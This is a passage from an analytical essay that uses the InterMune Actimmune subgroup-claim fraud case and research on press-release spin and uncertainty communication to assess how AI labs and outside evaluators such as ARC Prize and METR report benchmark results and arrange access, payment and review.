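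InterMune's 70% came from the third row. Subtracting that row from the first leaves about 10 deaths among 36 severe patients on Actimmune and 7 among 40 on the placebo, so the drug seemed to help the milder cases and harm the severe ones. Some drugs do that, but the same pattern can appear by chance when someone keeps moving the boundary between groups.

### The release, line by line

| What InterMune wrote | What the trial supported |
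| --- | --- |
| Headline: data "Demonstrating Survival Benefit of Actimmune in IPF" (the lung disease) | A possible benefit, with a p-value of 0.084 across all patients |
| Subheading: "Reduces Mortality by 70%" in mild to moderate disease | An idea to test in another trial |
| Text: a "statistically significant" benefit in that group, with a p-value of 0.004 | A correct calculation that made no allowance for the other analyses |
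| Lower down: the trial missed its primary endpoint | True, but it had missed all ten secondary endpoints as well |
| Next sentence: "Importantly", a "strong positive trend" in survival among all patients | A fair description of a weak result, except for "strong" |
| Harkonen's quotation: the only treatment "demonstrated to have clinical benefit" | Nobody had yet demonstrated a benefit |

The headline was the worst line because it applied the claim to everyone with the disease, while the subheading at least named the subgroup. But InterMune didn't disclose anywhere in the release that it had chosen the subgroup after seeing the data. Even someone who read every word couldn't properly discount the 70% figure, whereas readers of ARC Prize's o3 report could discount the score it gave.

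Even specialist readers who noticed the missed endpoint could accept the survival claim. BioCentury's *Actimmune misses hurdle, but gains gold* (2002), published six days later, reported the missed endpoint in its first paragraph, then stated as fact that Actimmune had "increased patient survival time".

InterMune also quoted an outside expert, Ganesh Raghu, who chaired the committee responsible for the trial's design. He called the mortality benefit "very compelling", but later said that he hadn't had the trial data and had relied on Harkonen's description of them. Readers assume that an expert quoted in an announcement has seen the evidence. Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu took a similar risk with o3's FrontierMath score.

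### Ten looks at pure noise

At the usual cutoff, the chance of a false alarm is one in 20, but only for a single test chosen in advance. If researchers run ten independent tests on pure noise, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

So a researcher who is free to pick the best of ten results will find a "significant" one about 40% of the time.

InterMune's p-value of 0.004 is much harder to get by luck. The trial had 19 planned endpoints, and three later analyses brought the total to 22. If all 22 were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.004 or lower would be 1 − 0.996^22, or about 8%. That is about 20 times the stated figure and above the usual 5% cutoff, but far below 40%. The subgroup result was a good reason to run another trial.

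The 8% isn't a corrected p-value either. The analyses covered many of the same patients and deaths, and such overlap usually makes a false alarm somewhat less likely than the formula suggests. But Harkonen had said that Crager would "cut that data and slice it" until they got the results they were looking for. The true chance of a false alarm therefore depends on how many more analyses he would have ordered if the third had disappointed him, which nobody knows. Christian Hennig made this point in a comment on Error Statistics' *Bad statistics* (2012), a post by the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A p-value describes a procedure, so if the procedure was never defined, there is no correct p-value to calculate afterwards.

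Michael Lew, for one, disagreed in the same discussion. He argued that the deaths are the same evidence however many times someone has analyzed the data, and that only our response should change. Mayo asked why the response should change if the evidence hadn't. Under either view, readers of a press release need to know about the other analyses.

### What happened to the subgroup

InterMune kept following the patients for three to five more months. In January 2003, InterMune (2003) reported that the 70% reduction in the mild to moderate group had shrunk to 49%, with 13 deaths on Actimmune and 26 on the placebo. Seven of the 12 new deaths were therefore in the Actimmune group. Twelve deaths are too few to show harm, and InterMune didn't say whether patients were still taking the drug. But a treatment that prevented 70% of deaths would probably not produce that split. With Crager's original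 boundary for good lung function, the p-value rose from 0.024 to 0.15.

InterMune had improved its wording by then. It called the subgroup analyses "exploratory" and wrote that they "continue to suggest" a more favorable effect in milder disease. It could have used those words in August, when it already knew how it had found the subgroup.

The proper test was a new trial, INSPIRE, which enrolled 826 patients with mild to moderate disease to find out whether the drug prolonged their lives. InterMune stopped it in March 2007 on the advice of its independent monitoring committee, because a planned interim analysis had crossed a preset boundary for lack of benefit (InterMune, 2007). According to FDAnews' *InterMune Discontinues Study of Actimmune for IPF*, 14.5% of patients on Actimmune had died, compared with 12.7% on the placebo. A rough 95% interval for the ratio of those death rates runs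 from 0.8 to 1.7, well above the ratio of 0.3 that a 70% reduction would give.

INSPIRE shows that the 2002 claim was wrong, but the release would have been misleading even if that trial had succeeded, because InterMune wrote that it had demonstrated a benefit when it had found only a promising pattern.

### Conviction and pardon

InterMune settled first. The Department of Justice's *Biopharmaceutical Firm Intermune to Pay U.S. Over $36 Million* (2006) announced that the company would pay more than $36.9 million over allegations that it had promoted Actimmune for an unapproved use. Prosecutors agreed to defer a criminal charge against it.

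A grand jury indicted Harkonen in 2008. *Memorandum & Order* (2009), in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the case before trial, summarizes the allegations. A specialty pharmacy had faxed the release to more than 2,000 lung doctors, and yearly sales of Actimmune rose from $11 million in 2000 to $141 million in 2003. The release can explain only part of that rise because, according to the indictment, InterMune began promoting the drug for lung disease in 2000.

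In 2009 the jury convicted Harkonen of wire fraud, which means using electronic communications to carry out a scheme to deceive, but acquitted him of misbranding, an offense under drug law. Prosecutors wanted ten years in prison, according to Nathan Schachtman, a lawyer who later co-wrote a brief supporting Harkonen. The judge, who had found it hard to identify a victim, instead imposed three years of probation, with six months of home confinement, and a $20,000 fine.

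An appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence in March 2013. President Trump pardoned Harkonen in January 2021. The White House (2021) described the offense as fraud based on "a misleading caption in a press release", a description that leaves out most of the evidence.

Harkonen's side objected that the Justice Department's news release about his conviction described the trial results as "falsified", although nobody had shown that he changed any data. An appeals court ruled that he couldn't sue under federal law to make the department correct the release (Mealey's, 2015).

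### When accurate numbers are not a defense

Harkonen's supporters had a serious case. The death counts, six among 126 patients and 21 among 128, were accurate, and the test Crager ran correctly gave a p-value of 0.004. Schachtman Law's *Multiplicity versus Duplicity* (2012) argues that the dispute came down to the verb "demonstrate". Schachtman thought "suggest" would have been better, but said scientists use "demonstrate" loosely all the time. He also pointed out that InterMune had cited the earlier Austrian study and promised fuller analyses at medical conferences. Elsewhere, he conceded that the release was "bad statistical practice" but doubted that this should be a crime.

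After the verdict, two prominent statisticians, Steven Goodman and Donald Rubin, submitted statements describing the range of views in their field about p-values. The government's position also looked inconsistent, because it had argued in a Supreme Court case about another drug company that a result can support a causal claim without being statistically significant. If prosecutors can punish one side of a dispute about inference, researchers may become afraid to interpret their data.

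In *United States v. W. Harkonen* (2013), the Ninth Circuit held that a statement can be fraudulent if it misleads people, even if it isn't "literally false". The judges agreed that "genuine debates of any sort are, by definition, not fraudulent", but the jury had found that Harkonen meant to deceive. His scientific methods weren't on trial. A former InterMune biostatistician had testified that later analyses of this kind are "good science" for generating ideas, but that he "winced" when he saw how conclusive the release sounded.

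The evidence of intent went well beyond the press release's choice of verb. Harkonen had told Crager not to send regulators all the later analyses, because "we didn't want to make it look like" the company was searching for a better result. He kept the full draft away from InterMune's clinical and statistical staff, and misled the company's lawyer about who had reviewed it. Thomas Fleming, who chaired the trial's monitoring committee, had told him that the trial hadn't shown a meaningful benefit. Harkonen then had Fleming removed from a call with regulators.

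The court's answer is weaker because the jury never heard the defense's best experts. Harkonen's lawyers called no statistician at trial, and the appeals court refused to overturn the verdict based on evidence that first appeared at sentencing. The Justice Department replied that, at most, those experts had called a survival benefit a defensible inference from inconclusive data, while InterMune had presented it as proven. That reply is persuasive, because the experts could defend Harkonen's opinion about the drug without defending a press release that hid how he had reached it.

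Patti Zettler thought scientists had little to fear from the case (*U.S. v. Harkonen*, Stanford Law School, 2013). Harkonen was an executive with a financial motive, and his release forecast peak sales of $400 million to $500 million a year. Prosecutors will rarely have such good evidence of what someone was thinking. The appeals ruling isn't binding precedent and concerns only American law. A careless AI evaluator is far from committing wire fraud, but an evaluator or lab that checks only whether each number is correct applies a weaker test than the court did.

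### Picking the best test setting

A lab does something similar to Harkonen's third analysis when it runs a model under several configurations and announces the highest score, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Suppose the maker of Lark 2, the imaginary bookkeeping model, tried six equally good settings, and scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The highest of the six scores would be about 2.5 points too high on average (1.27 × 2), which would account for more than half of Lark 2's four-point lead over the median bookkeeper.

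The comparison fails when one setting really is better. A new harness or a higher reasoning setting changes what the model can do, and customers who buy that configuration benefit. Harkonen's new boundaries, by contrast, changed only which patients he counted. Astra's gain from OpenAI's memory features was also far too large to have come from a lucky run.

OpenAI also disclosed that it picks the highest score, whereas InterMune hid its search. And a lab can find out much sooner whether its high score was luck. INSPIRE took more than three years from first enrolment to its end, but an evaluator can rerun the winning configuration on fresh tasks within days and publish that score instead.

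## Experiments on caveats and exaggeration in press releases

Since BioCentury repeated InterMune's survival claim in 2002, researchers have measured how often journalists pass on exaggerations from press releases. A few have also run experiments to test whether more careful wording changes news coverage or what readers believe. Almost all of this research is about medicine.

### From the paper to the news

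*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 health-related press releases, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the journal articles behind them and with 668 national news stories on the same research. The researchers looked for advice that was more direct than the article's, causal claims based only on correlations, and conclusions about people based on studies of animals, cells or simulations. They did not count exaggeration in the journal article itself.

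| Type of exaggeration | Releases containing it | News containing it when the release did | News containing it when the release did not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Sumner and colleagues also give these differences as odds ratios of 6.5, 20 and 56, which are easy to misread. Exaggerated causal claims appeared in 81% of news stories when the release contained them and 18% when it didn't, so they were 4.5 times as common. The odds ratio is higher because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds here are about 4.3 and 0.22, which gives a ratio of about 20.

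The study can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because some findings may tempt both press officers and journalists to overstate them in the same way. But journalists get much of their science news from press releases, so it would be surprising if the wording had no influence. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, a follow-up on 534 journal press releases, also identified the release as the main source of exaggeration.

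In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012) had already looked further back, at the abstracts of journal articles. They studied spin, meaning reporting that makes a treatment look better than the data support, whether or not the writer intends it. Examples include leaving out a missed primary endpoint and featuring a favorable subgroup, which can happen as easily in a scientific paper as in a press release.

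One study examined 70 press releases about randomized trials. Spin appeared in 26 of the 28 releases for articles whose summary had spin in its conclusion, and in 7 of the other 42. Among the 41 trials that got news coverage, spin appeared in 17 summaries, 19 releases and 21 news stories, so journalists seem to have introduced it in only about two cases.

The researchers also had separate pairs of assessors judge each treatment from the full article or from the press release alone. Those who read the articles rated 38 treatments as beneficial, 18 as neutral and 14 as not beneficial, while those who read the releases rated 55, 2 and 13. Clear failures still looked like failures in the releases, but very few treatments still looked neutral. The sample was small, and the reviewers agreed only moderately on what counted as spin, so the exact figures are uncertain.

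### Does exaggeration attract coverage?

A press officer might accept all this and still exaggerate in order to get into the news. Sumner and colleagues found no significant difference in coverage between releases with and without exaggeration. However, the exaggerated releases did slightly better in all three comparisons:

| Type of exaggeration | Exaggerated releases that got coverage | Other releases that got coverage |
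| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice to readers | 59% | 52% |
| Causal claims | 57% | 50% |
| Conclusions about people | 50% | 43% |

The confidence intervals allow for an advantage of more than 20 percentage points, so these results are weak evidence that exaggeration doesn't increase coverage. The researchers also couldn't tell, without an experiment, how much coverage the same study would have received with more careful wording.

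### A trial with real press releases

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with nine British press offices at universities, journals and research funders. The offices sent in drafts of health-related press releases shortly before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned each of 312 drafts to one of four groups.

For 64 drafts, the researchers suggested changes to make the headline and main claims match the evidence. If a study had only observed that wine drinkers got cancer more often, they suggested writing that wine "may" increase the risk or is "linked" to it. They allowed "increases" for experiments. For another 79 drafts, they suggested adding a sentence about whether the study could show cause and effect, which was a caveat if the study was observational. They suggested both changes for 80 drafts. For the 89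 control drafts, they suggested only an irrelevant change, such as replacing "beverage" with "drink".

The researchers didn't tell the press offices which group a draft was in, and the offices could reject any suggestion. Researchers who didn't know the group assignments then coded 2,257 news stories.

The trial changed fewer press releases than its size suggests. Of the 144 drafts in the two groups assigned to receive more accurate claims, 55 already matched the evidence and 30 contained no causal claim. Press offices accepted the new main claim in 35 of the remaining 59. They accepted headline changes less often, in 9 of 22 cases. Of the 159 drafts assigned to receive an explanatory sentence, 48 already had one, and press offices accepted the addition in 66 of the other 111.

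Many control releases were also careful, so the groups were similar. In the published releases, 76% of headlines matched the evidence in the groups assigned that change, compared with 70% in the others. For main claims, the figures were 91% and 82%.

Adams and colleagues therefore analyzed the results in two ways. They first compared the groups as randomly assigned, which is the fairer test but can easily miss an effect when the groups barely differ. They then compared releases by their published wording. This comparison shows larger differences, but it isn't randomized because the press offices chose the wording.

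| Outcome | By random assignment: change suggested or not | By published wording: careful or not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News headlines that matched the evidence | 56% and 52% | 60% and 32% |
| Main news claims that matched the evidence | 62% and 60% | 67% and 39% |
| News stories that addressed cause and effect | 15% and 10% | 20% and under 1% |

Only the headline difference was statistically significant in the randomized comparison, and it's hard to interpret. It came entirely from the group for which the researchers suggested both more accurate claims and a caveat, where 62% of news headlines matched the evidence. When they suggested only more accurate claims, the figure was 49%, slightly below the controls' 52%. It would be odd if a careful headline worked only when a caveat appeared further down, so chance probably explains some of this pattern. The trial was too small to compare the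 four groups reliably.

The two columns are still compatible. If the differences in the right-hand column were entirely due to the wording, more accurate main claims would raise the share of accurate news claims by 28 points. But the share of releases with such claims differed by only 9 points between the randomized groups, so the expected gain was about 2.5 points (28 × 0.09), and the observed gain was 2. The sentence about cause and effect appeared in 40% of releases in the groups due to get it and 17% of the others. Under the same assumption, that implies a gain of about 4.6 points, and the observed gain was 5. The randomized results are therefore about what the researchers should have seen if careful wording worked, but they are too imprecise to rule out no effect.

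The result for caveats is the most convincing, although it is observational. Journalists could have found a study's limitations in the journal article, but they almost never mentioned them unless the press release did. Even when it did, about four in five stories left them out.

### The cost of caution

Press releases got news coverage 55% of the time whether or not the researchers had suggested more accurate claims. Those with a suggested explanatory sentence got coverage 53% of the time, compared with 56% for those without one. Neither suggestion made a significant difference.

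Either change could still modestly reduce the chance of coverage. The confidence intervals allow for a drop of up to about nine percentage points for more accurate claims and about six for the explanatory sentence. Since many releases didn't change, the true effect of changing one could be somewhat larger. The researchers also counted only whether a release got any coverage, so a front-page story counted the same as a short item deep in a website.

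When Adams and colleagues sorted the releases by their published wording, 66% of those with the explanatory sentence got coverage, compared with 52% of the others. Sumner and colleagues had found a similar gap for caveats about causal claims (69% to 51%), though from few releases. They suggested that press offices may include caveats mainly when they already expect a lot of interest. That seems more likely than journalists seeking out caveats, especially as the randomized comparison showed a slight difference in the opposite direction.

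Press offices had also become more careful without the researchers' help. Fewer than 10% of releases about observational studies contained a caveat about causation in 2014 and 2015, but more than 30% of the drafts in the trial already did. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that the share of releases overstating causal claims fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015. The December 2014 paper by Sumner and colleagues may have contributed, but the timing alone can't show that.

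### What spin does to readers

More accurate wording in the news is useful only if it affects what people believe. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* reviewed 35 reports about spin and found only two that examined its effect on readers.

*Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), a randomized trial by Isabelle Boutron and colleagues, gave 300 clinicians with research experience abstracts of cancer trials that had missed their primary endpoint. The clinicians read either the original abstract or a version rewritten without spin. Those who read the original rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10, with a confidence interval of 0.07 to 1.35.

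They also rated the trial as less rigorous, so they seem to have noticed a problem and still thought better of the drug. And they were more interested in reading the full article, which suggests that spin can attract attention even from experts.

Patients and caregivers responded more strongly. For *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people from an online patient community. Each read one news story, either as published with spin or rewritten without it, and rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, again from 0 to 10.

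| Research behind the story | With spin | Without spin | Difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory or animal study | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early trial without random assignment | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Later randomized trial | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

With spin, readers were about as hopeful about a drug tested on animals as about one tested in a large trial on people.

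These differences are probably larger than those ordinary news produces. When several stories about a study contained spin, the researchers picked the worst. They also added cautions to the rewritten versions, such as a sentence saying that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells are approved for patients. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of removing hype and adding caveats, not the effect of either alone. Only about 1% of the people invited took part, and more than 80% of participants were women. This makes the size of the effect in the general public uncertain, though it doesn't undermine the comparison between the versions.

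### Numerical ranges and vague hedges

Evaluators may worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531.

In the first experiment, some people read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Other participants saw equivalent texts about tigers in India or global temperatures. Average trust in the numbers, on a seven-point scale, was 4.52 with no statement of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague statement. The drop for the range wasn't statistically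 significant.

In the four online experiments combined, a range slightly reduced trust in the number, by 0.15 standard deviations, and had no clear effect on trust in the people who produced it. The vague statement reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and in its source by 0.21. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found that ranges had much the same effect in a survey experiment about Covid-19 figures with 10,519 people.

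The BBC experiment used a real article about unemployment. Readers who saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure was less certain than readers who saw only 3.9% did, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians just as much. The word "estimated" alone had no clear effect on how certain readers thought the figure was, and it made no difference in one of the online experiments. If an evaluator writes only "an estimated 11 hours", readers probably won't realize that the number is uncertain.

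Very wide ranges don't seem to destroy trust either. In the third experiment, some people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. In relative terms, that range is wider than METR's interval of 5 to 40 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. The range didn't significantly reduce trust in the number, but writing it as "±99,000" did. The plus-or-minus form didn't significantly reduce trust in the next experiment, so the difference may have been due to chance.

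Readers may also fail to notice how wide a range is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range in the second experiment, people's sense of how uncertain the number was hardly changed. A range of 5 to 40 hours may therefore seem no more uncertain to a general reader than one of 10 to 13 hours.

Van der Bles and colleagues point out that readers should rely less on a number when it is uncertain, so a loss of trust isn't always a problem. The vague statement is worse because it lowers trust without telling readers how far off the number might be.

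### Studies of AI claims

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to test how an outside evaluator's endorsement at a launch affects readers, or whether readers discount a benchmark score when they learn that the lab paid for the benchmark. The closest study is *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), which tested how a model's description affects the people who then use it.

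The researchers showed 162 people a page with an AI model's supposed name and ratings for reasoning, speed and creativity, then gave each person one of six GPT or Claude models to use. They based the reasoning and creativity ratings on a public leaderboard. A third of the participants saw an accurate description of their model, a third saw a description of a better model, and a third saw a description of a worse one. Before using their model, people who expected the better one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who expected the worse one.

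Participants then used the model to create an image, write a job application message and invent funny acronyms. The two groups' ratings moved closer together but still differed. The quality of the work depended on the real model, not on its description. People changed their opinions based on whether the model had met their expectations, not on how good their work was.

This suggests that hands-on use won't quickly correct a misleading launch claim. But Morabito and colleagues gave people false information about which model they were using, a much bigger deception than leaving out the harness. The page also didn't attribute its ratings to an outside evaluator, so the study didn't measure how much an evaluator's name adds to the effect.

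People seem to want independent checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites polling in which Americans preferred independent expert evaluation of AI to companies' own assessments, and research from several other industries in which auditing made companies' claims more credible. People interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) liked the idea of AI labels from an unbiased third party. But stated preferences may not predict how people respond to a real label. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews earlier experiments with conflicting results. For example, security seals made shoppers trust websites more, but a 2024 study found that AI certification labels had no effect.

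Experts don't necessarily follow benchmark results closely either. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about leaderboards that rank AI models. Five had known little or nothing about them. Those who used the rankings mostly distrusted them but still treated them as a rough guide, and seven of the eight chose models mainly on colleagues' recommendations. Eight people recruited largely through one Canadian university can't represent the field, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that technical readers will know what a benchmark score means.

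### Applying this to AI launches

The medical findings about news coverage are the least relevant to AI evaluators, because reporters will write about a flagship AI model whatever the evaluator's caveats. Only about half of the university and journal releases got any coverage, so press officers had reason to worry that a caveat would lose them a story. Evaluators have more reason to worry that the lab will cut the caveat or choose a different quotation, and nobody has tested how often that happens. In the trial by Adams and colleagues, press offices rejected more than half of the suggested headline changes, even though they had volunteered and had no product to sell, so a lab would probably reject more.

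The finding that journalists repeat the wording in front of them probably carries over to joint announcements. It is less reassuring for an evaluator than for a university, because the lab writes the launch headline. But the evaluator can publish its own account at the same time, as ARC Prize did while the 99.9% score for GPT-6 Astra was spreading.

The evaluator's own summary is especially important. Yavchitz and colleagues found that spin usually started in the summary of the scientific article, before a press officer was involved. ARC Prize made a similar mistake when it left the harness out of the human-parity claim at the top of its post.

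The advice to write "may" doesn't directly apply to a test score. ARC Prize measured 99.9%, so it would be wrong to write that Astra "may have scored 99.9%". The missing information was the test condition, which an evaluator can put in the claim itself or in a separate caveat. The results from Adams and colleagues give some reason to put it in the claim. Two-thirds of news stories had an accurate main claim when the press release did, but only a fifth included the release's separate explanation. The comparison is imperfect because 39% of stories had an accurate main claim even when the release didn't.

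Researchers could fairly easily repeat the study by Sumner and colleagues with AI launches. But *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) explains that claims about what models can do have largely moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blogs, so there is often no journal article to compare the announcement with. For jointly announced results, researchers could use the evaluator's report instead and check what the lab's page and the news coverage changed.

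An experiment on caveats in quotations would be even more useful, because a quotation is often the only text on a lab's launch page that the evaluator controls. Adams and colleagues put most of their caveats in the body of the release because it was usually impractical to get scientists to approve new quotations before publication. They thought caveats inside quotations would probably reach the news more often, but didn't test this.

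## What to agree before the event: access, money, review and timing

By launch day, an outside evaluator has little chance to negotiate anything beyond its own quotation. The parties usually settle the money, the test conditions and the review of drafts weeks earlier. This table shows who held which powers in the main cases so far:

| Case | Who paid | Who chose the test conditions | Who could delay or edit | Who spoke first | Who could correct |
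| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC Prize on o3, 2024 | ARC Prize funded itself; payer for the runs undisclosed | OpenAI chose the computing levels | Undisclosed | Both, on stage | ARC Prize, on its own site |
| Epoch AI on o3, 2024 | OpenAI | OpenAI, which ran the test | OpenAI could keep its role secret | OpenAI | Epoch, once OpenAI let it name its client |
| Mathematical Olympiad, 2025 | Each lab, for its own run | Each lab, apart from the problems | The organisers could only ask labs to wait | OpenAI, two days before Google | The organisers |
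| METR on OpenAI models, 2025 to 2026 | METR's donors; OpenAI gave free access | METR | OpenAI could refuse approval | Same day, for GPT-5 | METR, using public information only |
| METR on Claude Opus 5.5, 2026 | METR's donors | METR | Anthropic could edit, with METR's sign-off | Same day | Undisclosed |
| ARC Prize on GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Donors, including labs; payer for the runs undisclosed | ARC Prize, after discussions with OpenAI | Nobody outside ARC Prize | OpenAI, in embargoed briefings | ARC Prize, on its own site |
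| AstraZeneca's vaccine, 2021 | The company and the US government | The company, US agencies and investigators | The company | The company | NIAID, but not the monitoring board |
| Remdesivir, 2020 | NIAID; Gilead supplied the drug | NIAID | NIAID | Gilead | NIAID |
| Actimmune, 2002 | InterMune | InterMune | InterMune | InterMune | InterMune |

No evaluator in the AI cases is known to have had the right to change the lab's launch page. Whether a lab paid an evaluator doesn't reliably show how much control the lab had. OpenAI paid Epoch and could keep the payment secret. It paid METR nothing but could still block METR's reports. ARC Prize described its 2024 team as self-funded, but it tested o3 at computing levels OpenAI picked.

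### ARC Prize's rules

ARC Prize takes donations from individuals, foundations and AI labs. It promises in its *Official Testing Policy* to disclose every donor and to give none of them any say over what it tests, how it tests or when it publishes. Donors also get no access to hidden tasks or future benchmark designs. ARC Prize says the five labs that became sponsors in November 2025 all agreed to its standard testing policy.

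The March 2026 version of ARC Prize's *Contribute to Open AI Progress* lists donations of $100,000 from Google, $25,000 from Nous Research and $10,000 from Prime Intellect. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on the list, but it was six months old when ARC Prize tested Astra. The list is also slightly incomplete. One $2,500 donor is anonymous, which hardly matters, but ARC Prize gives no amount for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

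On the same page, ARC Prize offered donors "influence" and said some could join advisory groups "contributing to next-gen benchmark criteria". It might also invite significant contributors onto the board. That is hard to reconcile with the testing policy, because a lab in such a group could learn early what the next benchmark would reward. There is no evidence that any lab has gained this advantage, and fundraising pages often promise more than donors receive. If the offer still stands, ARC Prize should limit it to donors that don't build models.

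ARC Prize requires staff and board members to disclose shares, advisory roles and past or pending jobs at any lab it tests. Anyone with such an interest stays out of decisions about testing that lab or publishing its results. As written, the rule doesn't cover an interest in a competitor, which matters because François Chollet and Mike Knoop, who both sit on the board, also founded Ndea, an AI research company.

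A panel of three academics reviews the policy and the methods but not individual results. It is a good sign that the panel includes Melanie Mitchell, who criticised the o3 result in 2024 because OpenAI had trained the model on ARC puzzles.

ARC Prize's policy requires it to publish results within 30 days of a new model's release, or within 30 days of finishing the test if the model is already public. Sponsors can't impose a longer embargo, so a lab can't suppress a bad score. The policy doesn't require publication on launch day, and ARC Prize chose to publish Astra's results that day.

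Only the makers of verified systems may display the "Verified" badge, and they must show it unaltered and only beside verified scores. If ARC Prize finds that someone has manipulated a result, for example by targeting the hidden tasks, it can remove the score, publicly declare it invalid and ban the offender from future tests.

Those penalties are for cheating on the test and don't cover a lab that presents a genuine score misleadingly, so OpenAI broke no ARC Prize rule when it compared Astra's 99.9% with a Sol score from a different harness. ARC Prize could require labs to print the harness and reasoning setting next to the badge. But a lab could still print the number without the badge, so the evaluator also needs a contract.

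### No verified score for Claude Fable 5

ARC Prize requires labs to keep nothing from tests on its semi-private tasks. Anthropic, however, required everyone who used its new model, Claude Fable 5, to let the company keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, ARC Prize therefore declined in June 2026 to run its verified tests and said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

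This was the right decision. Even if Anthropic never misused the tasks, people would have had reason to doubt its later scores on them. ARC Prize was stricter here than with its $10,000 limit per run, which all twelve Astra runs exceeded.

As a result, one of the strongest models on the market had no score. In July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that, according to ARC Prize, "Fable-class" models reached around 20% on ARC-AGI-3, but did not say whether that score was verified. The two organisations presumably agreed on terms later, because ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 97.72%, dated 9 November, for Claude Fable 5.2.

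Evaluators that did test Fable 5 had a different problem, because Anthropic's filters stopped many prompts about biology, cybersecurity and AI engineering before they reached the model. Depending on the setup, the user got a refusal or an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Vals AI, a benchmarking company, published its results both ways. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second with the older model filling in, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. Before testing, an evaluator should therefore ask how it can tell which model produced each answer.

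Evaluators also need enough time. *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize, 2026) discloses that ARC Prize had only a short window to test another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, and ran ARC-AGI-3 at a single reasoning level, "high". Opus 5 scored 30.2%. Six weeks later, OpenAI put that score in a table beside 99.9%, the best result from Astra's six settings. Astra scored 54.8% at its own "high" setting with the Standard harness. Labs define these settings differently, but 54.8% is still a fairer comparison than 99.9%.

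### Payment

OpenAI and the evaluators disagree about whether labs should pay for outside testing. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors in cash or computing credit, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results.

METR is one evaluator that won't take a fee, as its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* confirms, though it accepts computing credit. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, and promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. Its donation policy used to be less strict. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, said in an undated forum post that METR was open to donations from individual lab employees, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding.

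Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, takes nearly the opposite view. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, because it wants evaluation to become a normal, well-funded industry. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome and takes no grants or investments from those organisations outside its contracts. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, asks for payment on some projects and declines it on others, and discloses which in every public report.

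Apollo's rule makes sense because donations make it easier for a lab to apply quiet pressure. A lab that agrees to a fixed fee before testing owes it whatever the result, while a donor can give nothing the next year. METR's rule is stricter, but few evaluators could afford to follow it. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026.

Evaluators that refuse labs' money still need access. A reader commented under METR's Frontier Risk Report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That is probably true for METR, but it is less true for ARC Prize, because labs want ARC Prize's scores for their launch pages.

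### Review

OpenAI's published contract excerpts set no deadline for approving an evaluator's report, so a slow review could make the evaluator miss launch day even if no one formally blocks the report. The excerpts also make the contract's terms confidential. One excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but that is far too late to help with a launch.

SecureBio gives labs less control. It shows them its reports in advance so they can identify confidential business information, but they have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". If SecureBio redacts something, it discloses whether the missing material affects its conclusions. These rules build on AEF-1, a standard SecureBio developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, so OpenAI seems willing to work with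 an evaluator that has such rules. For the same model, METR accepted that OpenAI could legally block some of its conclusions.

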